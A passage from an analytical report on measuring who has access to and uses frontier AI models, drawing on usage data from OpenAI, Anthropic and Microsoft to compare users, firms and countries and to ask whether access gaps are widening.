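The threshold z is the level at which a model can do something important, such as take over a defended network. If z is 85 in the invented population, H is 1%, and H drops to zero when the top ten lose their access. The measure's weakness is that someone has to choose z, and a slightly different choice could change the result a lot.

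A single score also combines fields that the formula for one user keeps separate, so a distribution for each field is more informative than one average.

### Accounts, products and skill

Developers can count accounts more easily than the people who use them. Thousands of employees may share one API key, and one enthusiast may have several accounts. Request counts are an even less reliable measure of how many people use a system, since one person can start 10,000 automated agents. Estimates based on devices can count the same person twice, so *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), which estimates the share of working-age people in each country who use AI, has to allow for people who use both a computer and a phone.

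*Measuring AI Diffusion* assumes that AI use on computers and AI use on phones are independent. If 20% of people use AI on a computer and 15% on a phone, then 3% (0.20 × 0.15) would use it on both, and the total would be 32%. But people who use AI on one device are probably more likely to use it on the other. If 10% actually use it on both, the total is only 25%. The paper acknowledges that its figures may be slightly too high for this reason.

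People can also benefit from a model they can't access, as when a hospital's security product runs Mythos in the background. Counting the hospital's staff as Mythos users would exaggerate what they can do, but counting them as people without access would leave out this benefit. A separate category for people who get a model's results through a product would probably be best.

Skill is harder to account for, because it varies between people with identical access. In the education study *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), both strong and weak participants gained from using AI, and the gap between them did not widen. But people who were better at working with the AI gained more from it. If a skilled free user in the invented population gets 30% more out of a model than the typical user, and an unskilled paying user gets 20% less, the free user scores 71.5 and the paying user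 64. A measure based only on tiers would wrongly rank the paying user higher, though it would still correctly describe what the developer offered each of them.

### Published attempts

*The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) compares three measures of AI use by country: Anthropic's data on Claude use, OpenAI's ranking of countries by ChatGPT use per person, and Microsoft's estimate of the share of people who use generative AI. The measures describe different things and don't all cover the same countries. Out of 141 countries, the analyses could use 114 for Claude, 88 for ChatGPT and 106 for Microsoft's measure. Anyone comparing the results has to check whether a difference is due to the missing countries.

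*The Delegation Divide* (2026) goes further than dividing use by population. It estimates how much of each country's work people could hand to AI agents, based on its mix of occupations, and then checks whether use of Claude is higher or lower than that estimate would suggest. This helps distinguish countries that lack access from those with less work that suits AI. The method is partly circular because Anthropic's models also rated which work suits AI. The data also count conversations rather than work that people actually handed over.

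OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) measures a version of the gap between top and median users by counting reasoning tokens, the text a model produces while it works through a problem. Among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, the user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many as the typical Plus subscriber.

This is one of the few published comparisons between a developer's staff and its customers, but it compares an average employee with a median subscriber, and a few very heavy users can pull an average far above the median. The true gap may be larger, though, because OpenAI left out its employees' use of the API and Codex. The subscriber figures also exclude the more expensive Pro plan, and using seven times as many tokens doesn't mean getting seven times as much done.

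A comparison within companies has a similar limit because it counts messages rather than measuring productivity. VentureBeat's *OpenAI report reveals a 6x productivity gap* reports that workers at the 95th percentile sent six times as many messages as the median employee at the same companies. The comparison does show that very large differences in use remain when everyone has the same subscription.

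The best framework for access itself comes from a paper on AI governance, *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025). It separates the availability of AI agents from their quality and from the number a person can run. Like long-standing research on the digital divide, it also distinguishes between a service that exists and one that people can afford and know how to use. Including the number of agents is an improvement because a benchmark score is the same whether someone runs one agent or 10,000.

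Sharp and colleagues suggest tracking the use of agents by income and place, comparing free and premium agents on standard tasks, and running controlled contests, such as negotiations, between agents from different tiers. They point out that much of this inequality is still unmeasured. Comparing free and premium agents would cover the 500 people on free models and the 190 on paid ones. To cover all the tiers, a researcher would also have to add the restricted version and the developer's internal model, which outsiders usually can't test.

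### What a developer could publish

Developers already hold much of the missing information. Four sets of figures would answer most questions about who has the strongest systems.

| Figure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Users per tier | People and organisations separately, by country, with an estimate of how many people use the model through a business account or a product |
| Fallback rates by field | The share of output that comes from the weaker model, for the median user and the user at the 95th percentile in each field |
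| Approvals and refusals | Applications, approvals, refusals and undecided cases at each tier, by the applicant's country and number of employees |
| Access lags | The dates when staff, outside testers, selected customers, paying users and free users first got the model |

Studies of fallback rates should follow the same users for several months, so that they still count people who give up on Fable. The developer could protect users' privacy by publishing only totals for broad fields, such as virology or software testing.

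Approval rates should be reported with the number of applications. If a programme approves 900 of 1,000 large companies and 9 of 10 small ones, the rate is 90% for both, but hardly any small companies applied. Others may have read the requirements and given up. Some countries will have so few applicants that the figures could identify those who applied, so a developer could combine neighbouring countries or report "fewer than ten".

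The date of first internal use is the most sensitive figure, but a developer could withhold it until the model goes on sale. If the model never goes on sale, the developer could publish the date after a fixed delay, such as six months.

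## What usage data show about people, firms and countries

Developers publish few of the figures in that table, so most of the evidence on who uses AI comes from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft's own reports. Anthropic concedes in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that a handful of laboratories hold the data on real use, and that their studies often answer the laboratories' own questions. Outsiders can study public collections of conversations however they like, but those lean towards casual use. Anthropic has let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude, though it collected the data itself.

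### A billion users

More than a billion people were using ChatGPT in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). OpenAI had counted more than 800 million weekly users in January, but the August release doesn't give a period for its figure, so the two numbers can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used generative AI from any company in the second quarter of 2026, according to RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site that covered Microsoft's latest release. Slightly over five billion people are in that age range, so this also comes to about a billion users.

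The two estimates don't fit together well. If ChatGPT alone has a billion users, and other people use only Gemini, Claude or a Chinese service, the total should be well above a billion. Either Microsoft's estimate is low, or OpenAI's count includes duplicate accounts and people outside the age range. In both estimates, someone who once asked a free model for a recipe counts the same as an engineer who runs Astra all day.

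The number of paying users would be a better measure of access to strong models, but OpenAI's usage data don't include it. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) uses a sample of messages up to September 2026 and pools the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. It shows how likely a message on each plan is to be about work, but not how many users each plan has. It also leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex, so it probably understates business and technical use. Anthropic's March and June reports on Claude don't give the share of users who pay either.

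### How much use runs on the strongest models

Anthropic has published the most direct evidence on which models people use. Anthropic (2026) found that Opus, the strongest class of Claude on general sale in the spring of 2026, handled 54% of sessions in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, but only 10% of conversations in its chat and office products.

Some people who used weaker models had access to a stronger one. Opus accounted for 51% of use among paying users of the Claude app in February, according to an earlier report by Anthropic. All of those users could have picked Opus, so lack of access doesn't explain why about half of paid use ran on weaker models. Sonnet was the default, and some users may have stuck with it to save their usage allowance.

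These two percentages also give a rough estimate of how much of Claude's use is paid. If paying users still chose Opus 51% of the time in the spring and free users never got it, paid accounts would have to produce about a fifth of all conversations for Opus to make up 10% of them (0.10 / 0.51 = 0.196). The share of users who pay is probably smaller, because subscribers presumably use Claude more than free users do. The estimate combines different months and slightly different products, so it could easily be off by several percentage points.

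Opus, the strongest class of model, was also used for a larger share of highly paid work. On the Claude app, it handled 34% of software developers' tasks and 12% of tutors' tasks. For each extra $10 an hour that a task normally pays, the Opus share rose by 1.5 percentage points in the app and 2.8 points through the API. Businesses that build software on the API pay for every token, so they have more reason to match the model to the task.

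No equivalent figure exists for Fable. As of mid-November, Anthropic had last updated its Economic Index, the series these reports belong to, on June 26, when Fable was off the market. OpenAI's public data break down ChatGPT use by topic, age, plan and country, but don't show how much of that use runs on Astra.

There also appears to be no public count of the people with access to a Mythos-class model. Anthropic has given only the number of organisations, about 50 in April and 200 in June. If each of those 200 had 25 approved users, as Anthropic's top tier now allows, 5,000 people would have access, or one for every 200,000 ChatGPT users. The true number could be much higher, because Anthropic opened Mythos to more applicants in October and its Defense tier has no default limit on users. The estimate also leaves out Anthropic's own staff.

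### The capability overhang

OpenAI uses the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what AI systems can do and what people do with them. It measures the gap by how many reasoning tokens people use. Heavy users on the $20 Plus plan used seven times as many as the median subscriber.

Price and eligibility can't explain that gap, because everyone in the comparison had the same plan. It could reflect a lack of skill or a lack of need, and the data don't show which. A subscriber who mostly wants help with emails loses nothing by using few reasoning tokens, while a chemist who doesn't know that the model can analyse her data may be losing a lot. OpenAI presents the overhang as a missed opportunity, but it has a commercial interest in that interpretation.

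Some of the gap may close as people gain experience. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that people gradually use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of work. But models are improving too. In January, OpenAI's *EU Economic Blueprint* (2026) said that frontier systems could do multi-step tasks that take an expert more than 30 minutes, but that most users relied on them for far simpler tasks. Anthropic now advertises Fable 5.2 for engineering work that lasts days, so the gap has widened for anyone whose habits have stayed the same since January.

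OpenAI's blueprint *The next chapter for AI in the EU* reports that, across more than 70 countries with the most ChatGPT users, the leading ones use three times as much thinking capability per person as the lagging ones. "Per person" is misleading, because the measure is the reasoning tokens used by the median active Plus subscriber, so it excludes people on the free plan and people without AI.

*OpenAI ranks India among top AI markets globally, highlights adoption gap* reports that India is among the top five countries on this measure. But in Anthropic's September 2025 index, Indians used Claude only 0.27 times as much as their share of the world's working-age population would suggest. Both can be true if a small group of Indian subscribers does very demanding work.

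Anthropic has noticed the same pattern in poorer countries generally, where technically skilled early adopters still dominate the user base. If more ordinary people in such a country subscribed, it could fall in OpenAI's ranking even though access had improved.

### Age, sex, education and pay

Over the year to mid-2026, the share of ChatGPT messages sent by people over 35 rose in nearly every country OpenAI examined, and by more than ten percentage points in France and Czechia. The figures include only users who told OpenAI their age, and because they are shares, they don't show whether younger people's use grew or fell.

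Evidence on gender is weaker. OpenAI doesn't ask for users' gender, so it guesses from first names and drops the ambiguous ones. Anthropic surveyed a random sample of Claude users from April and linked about 9,700 responses to what those people did with Claude in May and June. Women made up 12% of respondents. Their share of all Claude users may differ, because people could choose whether to respond and Anthropic excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers.

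The survey is more useful for comparing how men and women use the product. After adjusting for occupation, Anthropic found that Claude Code's share of sessions was 6.3 percentage points lower for women than for men. The share of sessions that run on Opus is 44 points higher in Claude Code than in other products. If these averages apply to both sexes, the difference in Claude Code use would lower the Opus share of women's sessions by about 2.8 points (6.3% of 44). In this sample, then, the choice of product probably led women to use the strongest models slightly less than men did.

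Anthropic has no direct record of users' income or schooling, so it infers something about both from their conversations. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the average value of tasks on the Claude app fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour, based on what American workers earn for such tasks. The education needed to understand the average prompt fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years. Personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total, partly because more casual users signed up. These changes suggest that Claude was slowly spreading beyond programmers and other well-paid professionals.

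Well-paid work still used more computing. In the spring data, a typical work conversation about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used 2.07 times as many tokens as one from the worst-paid third. There were large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens. The kind of output people asked for accounted for around 44% of the overall pattern, since well-paid jobs involve more outputs such as apps, which take many tokens to produce.

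An occupation's wage is an imperfect guide to the user's own wage. A student who asks for an investment analysis looks like a financial professional in these data. The company reports also cover only people who already use the product, so finding out whether poor or less educated people are less likely to use AI at all requires a survey that includes non-users.

### Which firms use AI, and how much

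*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers organisations that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large employers, between January 2024 and March 2026. The amount of text the product generated grew sevenfold from June 2025 to March 2026. Half of that growth came from organisations that already had the product in June 2025, which generated about four times as much text by the end of the period, and the rest came from new customers.

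American public companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise were larger and more valuable than those that didn't, and they spent more heavily on research and on sales and administration. The study compared 417 buyers with 11,784 non-buyers, but these counts don't give an adoption rate because OpenAI used only a random sample of its customers, to avoid revealing too much about its business. Some non-buyers may use Claude or another rival, so the true difference between users and non-users could be larger than the measured one.

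Business surveys are better for finding out how many firms use any AI, because they can include firms that use none. But respondents misremember or exaggerate what they do. Yes-or-no questions also don't distinguish a bank with thousands of AI users from a shop whose owner occasionally uses a chatbot.

Inside companies, junior staff use ChatGPT most. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that six months after their employer bought it, early-career employees sent 13 more messages a week than executives. Many surveys have instead found that leaders use AI more. OpenAI's figures are probably more reliable for this product because they come from actual messages at 1,764 organisations, although many users had no job title on record. Message counts would also understate executives' use if they give the same model fewer but harder tasks.

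The largest differences are between companies. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks the company's enterprise customers each month by output tokens per active user. It compares the top tenth, which it calls frontier firms, with typical firms in the middle tenth.

| Measure, mid-2026 | Typical firms | Frontier firms |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per active user | 1 | 8.3 |
| Active users who use plugins each week | 9% | 21% |
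| Active users who use skills each week | 3% | 19% |

Plugins connect the model to a company's data and tools, and skills are reusable instructions for a particular job. At OpenAI, 95% of active users use plugins every week. The gap in tokens ranged from 5.3 times in manufacturing to 11.7 times among information and technology companies.

The token gap tripled in five months, from 2.6 times in January. Agents probably explain much of this increase, because they work through long tasks in many steps and so generate far more text than a chatbot does. Ordinary ChatGPT still produced most of the output in the period that Chatterji and colleagues studied, which ended in March, but by June Codex produced 64% of it.

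A few heavy users can greatly raise a company's average. In a hypothetical firm with 100 active users, 95 each generate one unit of text, the same as staff at a typical firm, and the other five run agents that generate 150 units each. The firm's average is (95 + 750) / 100, or 8.45 units, enough to match the frontier firms even though nearly all of its users generate only a typical amount.

The ranking is also redone every month, so the top tenth of firms in June may not be the same companies as in January. OpenAI describes the leading firms as "pulling away", but it would have to follow the same firms over time to show that particular ones are. Typical firms' token use also roughly doubled or more over the year in every industry.

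*Introducing B2B Signals*, an earlier OpenAI report, found a 3.5-fold gap in "intelligence per worker", up from 2-fold in April 2025. OpenAI defined that measure differently from the later one, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. The earlier report is still useful because it separates how often people use AI from how intensively they use it. The number of messages explained only 36% of the gap.

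All these firms can buy the same public models, so the differences must come mainly from how they use them and what they spend. Neither OpenAI's enterprise reports nor Anthropic's Economic Index gives the share of spending that comes from a few very large customers. Anthropic does report that the ten most common tasks made up 33% of API traffic in February, but that traffic could come from thousands of small customers or a few very large ones.

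### Where people use AI

Microsoft's estimates cover the most countries and aren't limited to one AI product. According to CoinGeek's *Global AI adoption climbs 1.5% in Q1 2026*, the company starts with telemetry, the usage records that its software sends back, and adjusts it for Microsoft's share of devices and for internet access. The estimates are probably least reliable where few people use Microsoft's software. They also count anyone who used generative AI during the quarter, regardless of how much they used it or which model they used.

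The first-quarter figures in the next table come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and its summary, Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). Most of the second-quarter figures come from RYT9 and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

| Share of working-age people who use generative AI | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | Change in points |
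|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | 73.3% | +3.2 |
| South Korea | 37.1% | 40.6% | +3.5 |
| United States | 31.3% | 33.0% | +1.7 |
| Global North | 27.5% | 28.8% | +1.3 |
| Japan | 22.5% | 24.7% | +2.2 |
| World | 17.8% | 18.8% | +1.0 |
| Global South | 15.4% | 16.2% | +0.8 |
| Thailand | 12.4% | 13.4% | +1.0 |

*UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (Jassem, 2026) reports that the Emirates extended their lead over second-placed Singapore, which reached 64.3%. Some of the least developed countries in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia had adoption rates below 10% in an earlier edition, Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*.

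The United States ranks only 21st in AI use, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American and only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 when it came out. A country can lead in access to the strongest models and still have many people who use no AI. The reverse is also possible. Nearly three-quarters of working-age people in the Emirates use AI, but that figure doesn't measure how many have access to Fable, let alone Mythos.

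Most AI users live in poorer countries. If Microsoft weights its averages by population, a world average usage rate of 18.8% implies that about a fifth of working-age people live in the Global North. The Global South would then have roughly two-thirds of the world's AI users, despite its lower usage rate, because it has far more people.

Anthropic's index of Claude use shows much larger differences. In September 2025, Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected from its working-age population, and Canada 2.9 times. Indonesia's figure was 0.36 and Nigeria's 0.2, so the average working-age Singaporean used Claude 23 times as much as the average working-age Nigerian. The index measures the amount of use, whereas Microsoft counts users. It also covers only one product, whose users are unusually technical. Even so, it suggests that heavy use of a leading company's models is much less evenly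 spread than use of AI in general.

A large country's total AI use can give a very different picture from its use per person. Anthropic reports that India accounted for 5.8% of Claude app use in November 2025, second only to the United States. Use also varies widely within India. OpenAI found that ten cities have around half of the country's AI users but less than a tenth of its people, so people in those cities are at least nine times as likely to use AI as other Indians.

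Microsoft attributes most of the differences between countries to basic conditions. Nearly four billion people lack what they need to use AI, such as electricity or an internet connection. The gap between North and South widens sharply among countries where output per person is below $20,000 a year. Language also limits use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text and fewer people use AI than income and internet access would predict. AI services are also unavailable in some countries, and OpenAI's map leaves out places where the company doesn't operate.

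Income doesn't fully explain differences in AI use, since the United Arab Emirates has more than twice the American rate. But someone without electricity is unaffected by whether Fable's classifiers flag too many biology questions or whether Mythos is open to small firms. Changes to safeguards and vetting affect people who already have much better access to AI than most of the world.

### Whether the gaps are closing

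Microsoft reports that the gap in AI adoption between rich and poor countries is widening. OpenAI says it is closing, and reports that Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose most in its ranking of messages per person in the second quarter. Much of the disagreement comes from how the companies measure the gap.

A country can rise in a ranking while the leader gets further ahead. Suppose people in one country go from 10 messages a month to 15 and overtake a neighbour with 14, while people in the leading country go from 100 to 120. The first country's distance from the leader has grown from 90 messages to 105, although the leader now sends eight times as many messages instead of ten. OpenAI's map shows only the change in rank. Some of the countries it highlights, such as Australia, Austria and Italy, are already rich.

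Microsoft's data are similarly ambiguous. From the first quarter to the second, adoption grew by 1.3 percentage points in the North and 0.8 in the South, so the gap widened from 12.1 points to 12.6. But in relative terms both grew by about 5%, so the North's rate stayed at nearly 1.8 times the South's. That is better for the South than the previous quarter, when adoption in the North grew more than twice as fast.

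| Gap | Earlier | Later | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption in the North minus the South, in points | 12.1, first quarter of 2026 | 12.6, second quarter | Wider |
| Adoption in the North divided by the South | 1.79, first quarter of 2026 | 1.78, second quarter | Almost unchanged |
| Top 20 countries' share of Claude use per person | 45%, in earlier data | 48%, February 2026 | Wider |
| Top five US states' share of Claude use per person | 30%, August 2025 | 24%, February 2026 | Narrower |
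| Tokens per user, frontier firms divided by typical firms | 2.6, January 2026 | 8.3, June | Wider |

Anthropic's figures for countries and states adjust for population, so a small rich country counts as much as India. On that measure, Claude use was becoming more equal among American states and slightly less equal among countries. The trend among states had slowed, however. Anthropic had expected them to reach roughly equal use per person in two to five years, but by February it expected five to nine.

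On this evidence, basic use of AI is spreading almost everywhere, and it is growing at roughly the same percentage rate in poorer countries as in richer ones. Intensive use is becoming more concentrated, at least among companies. These trends are compatible because a person needs only a phone and a free account to become a user, while running agents all day takes money, suitable work and practice. None of the data track access to the top tier over time.

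### Who gains most from using AI

If people who start early get better at using AI, their advantage could last even after others get the same models. Anthropic compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The earlier group was about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The difference fell to about three points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, and was about four when it also controlled for the model, the purpose and the country.

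This could mean that people learn with practice, in which case latecomers would lag for a while but eventually catch up. It could also mean that early users were already more skilled, or that people who got poor results gave up and dropped out of the data. Anthropic acknowledges both alternatives. The measure of success is also questionable because Claude judged whether each conversation had gone well.

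Users generally believe they benefit from AI. In Anthropic's survey, 86% said it made them faster and 69% said it improved the quality of their work. Those who most often handed whole tasks to AI were also the most likely to say it had made their skills more valuable. They may be right, but people who are enthusiastic about AI are more likely to delegate to it and to report good results. The survey also measured opinions rather than output.

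Experiments are better evidence because researchers decide who gets the AI. Chatterji and colleagues conclude from this research that the effects depend on the worker, the task, and how people evaluate and use the model's output. So there is no general answer to whether AI helps weaker or stronger performers more. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, the education study mentioned earlier, the gap between strong and weak participants did not widen.

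Junior workers show why the effect is hard to predict. They use ChatGPT more than their managers do, which could help them catch up. In Anthropic's survey, first-year workers' estimates of the share of their tasks that AI could do were about ten percentage points higher than those of workers with at least 15 years' experience. Early-career respondents were also the most worried about losing their jobs. A model that can do more of a junior employee's job might make that employee more productive, or might lead the employer to hire fewer junior staff.

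An experiment that gives everyone the same model doesn't measure the effect of unequal access. People already use the strongest models more often, and more computing power, for highly paid work. Even if AI helped weaker performers most when everyone had the same model, stronger performers could gain more by using a better one. Testing this would require giving some participants a free model and others Fable, then comparing both groups with people who had no AI.
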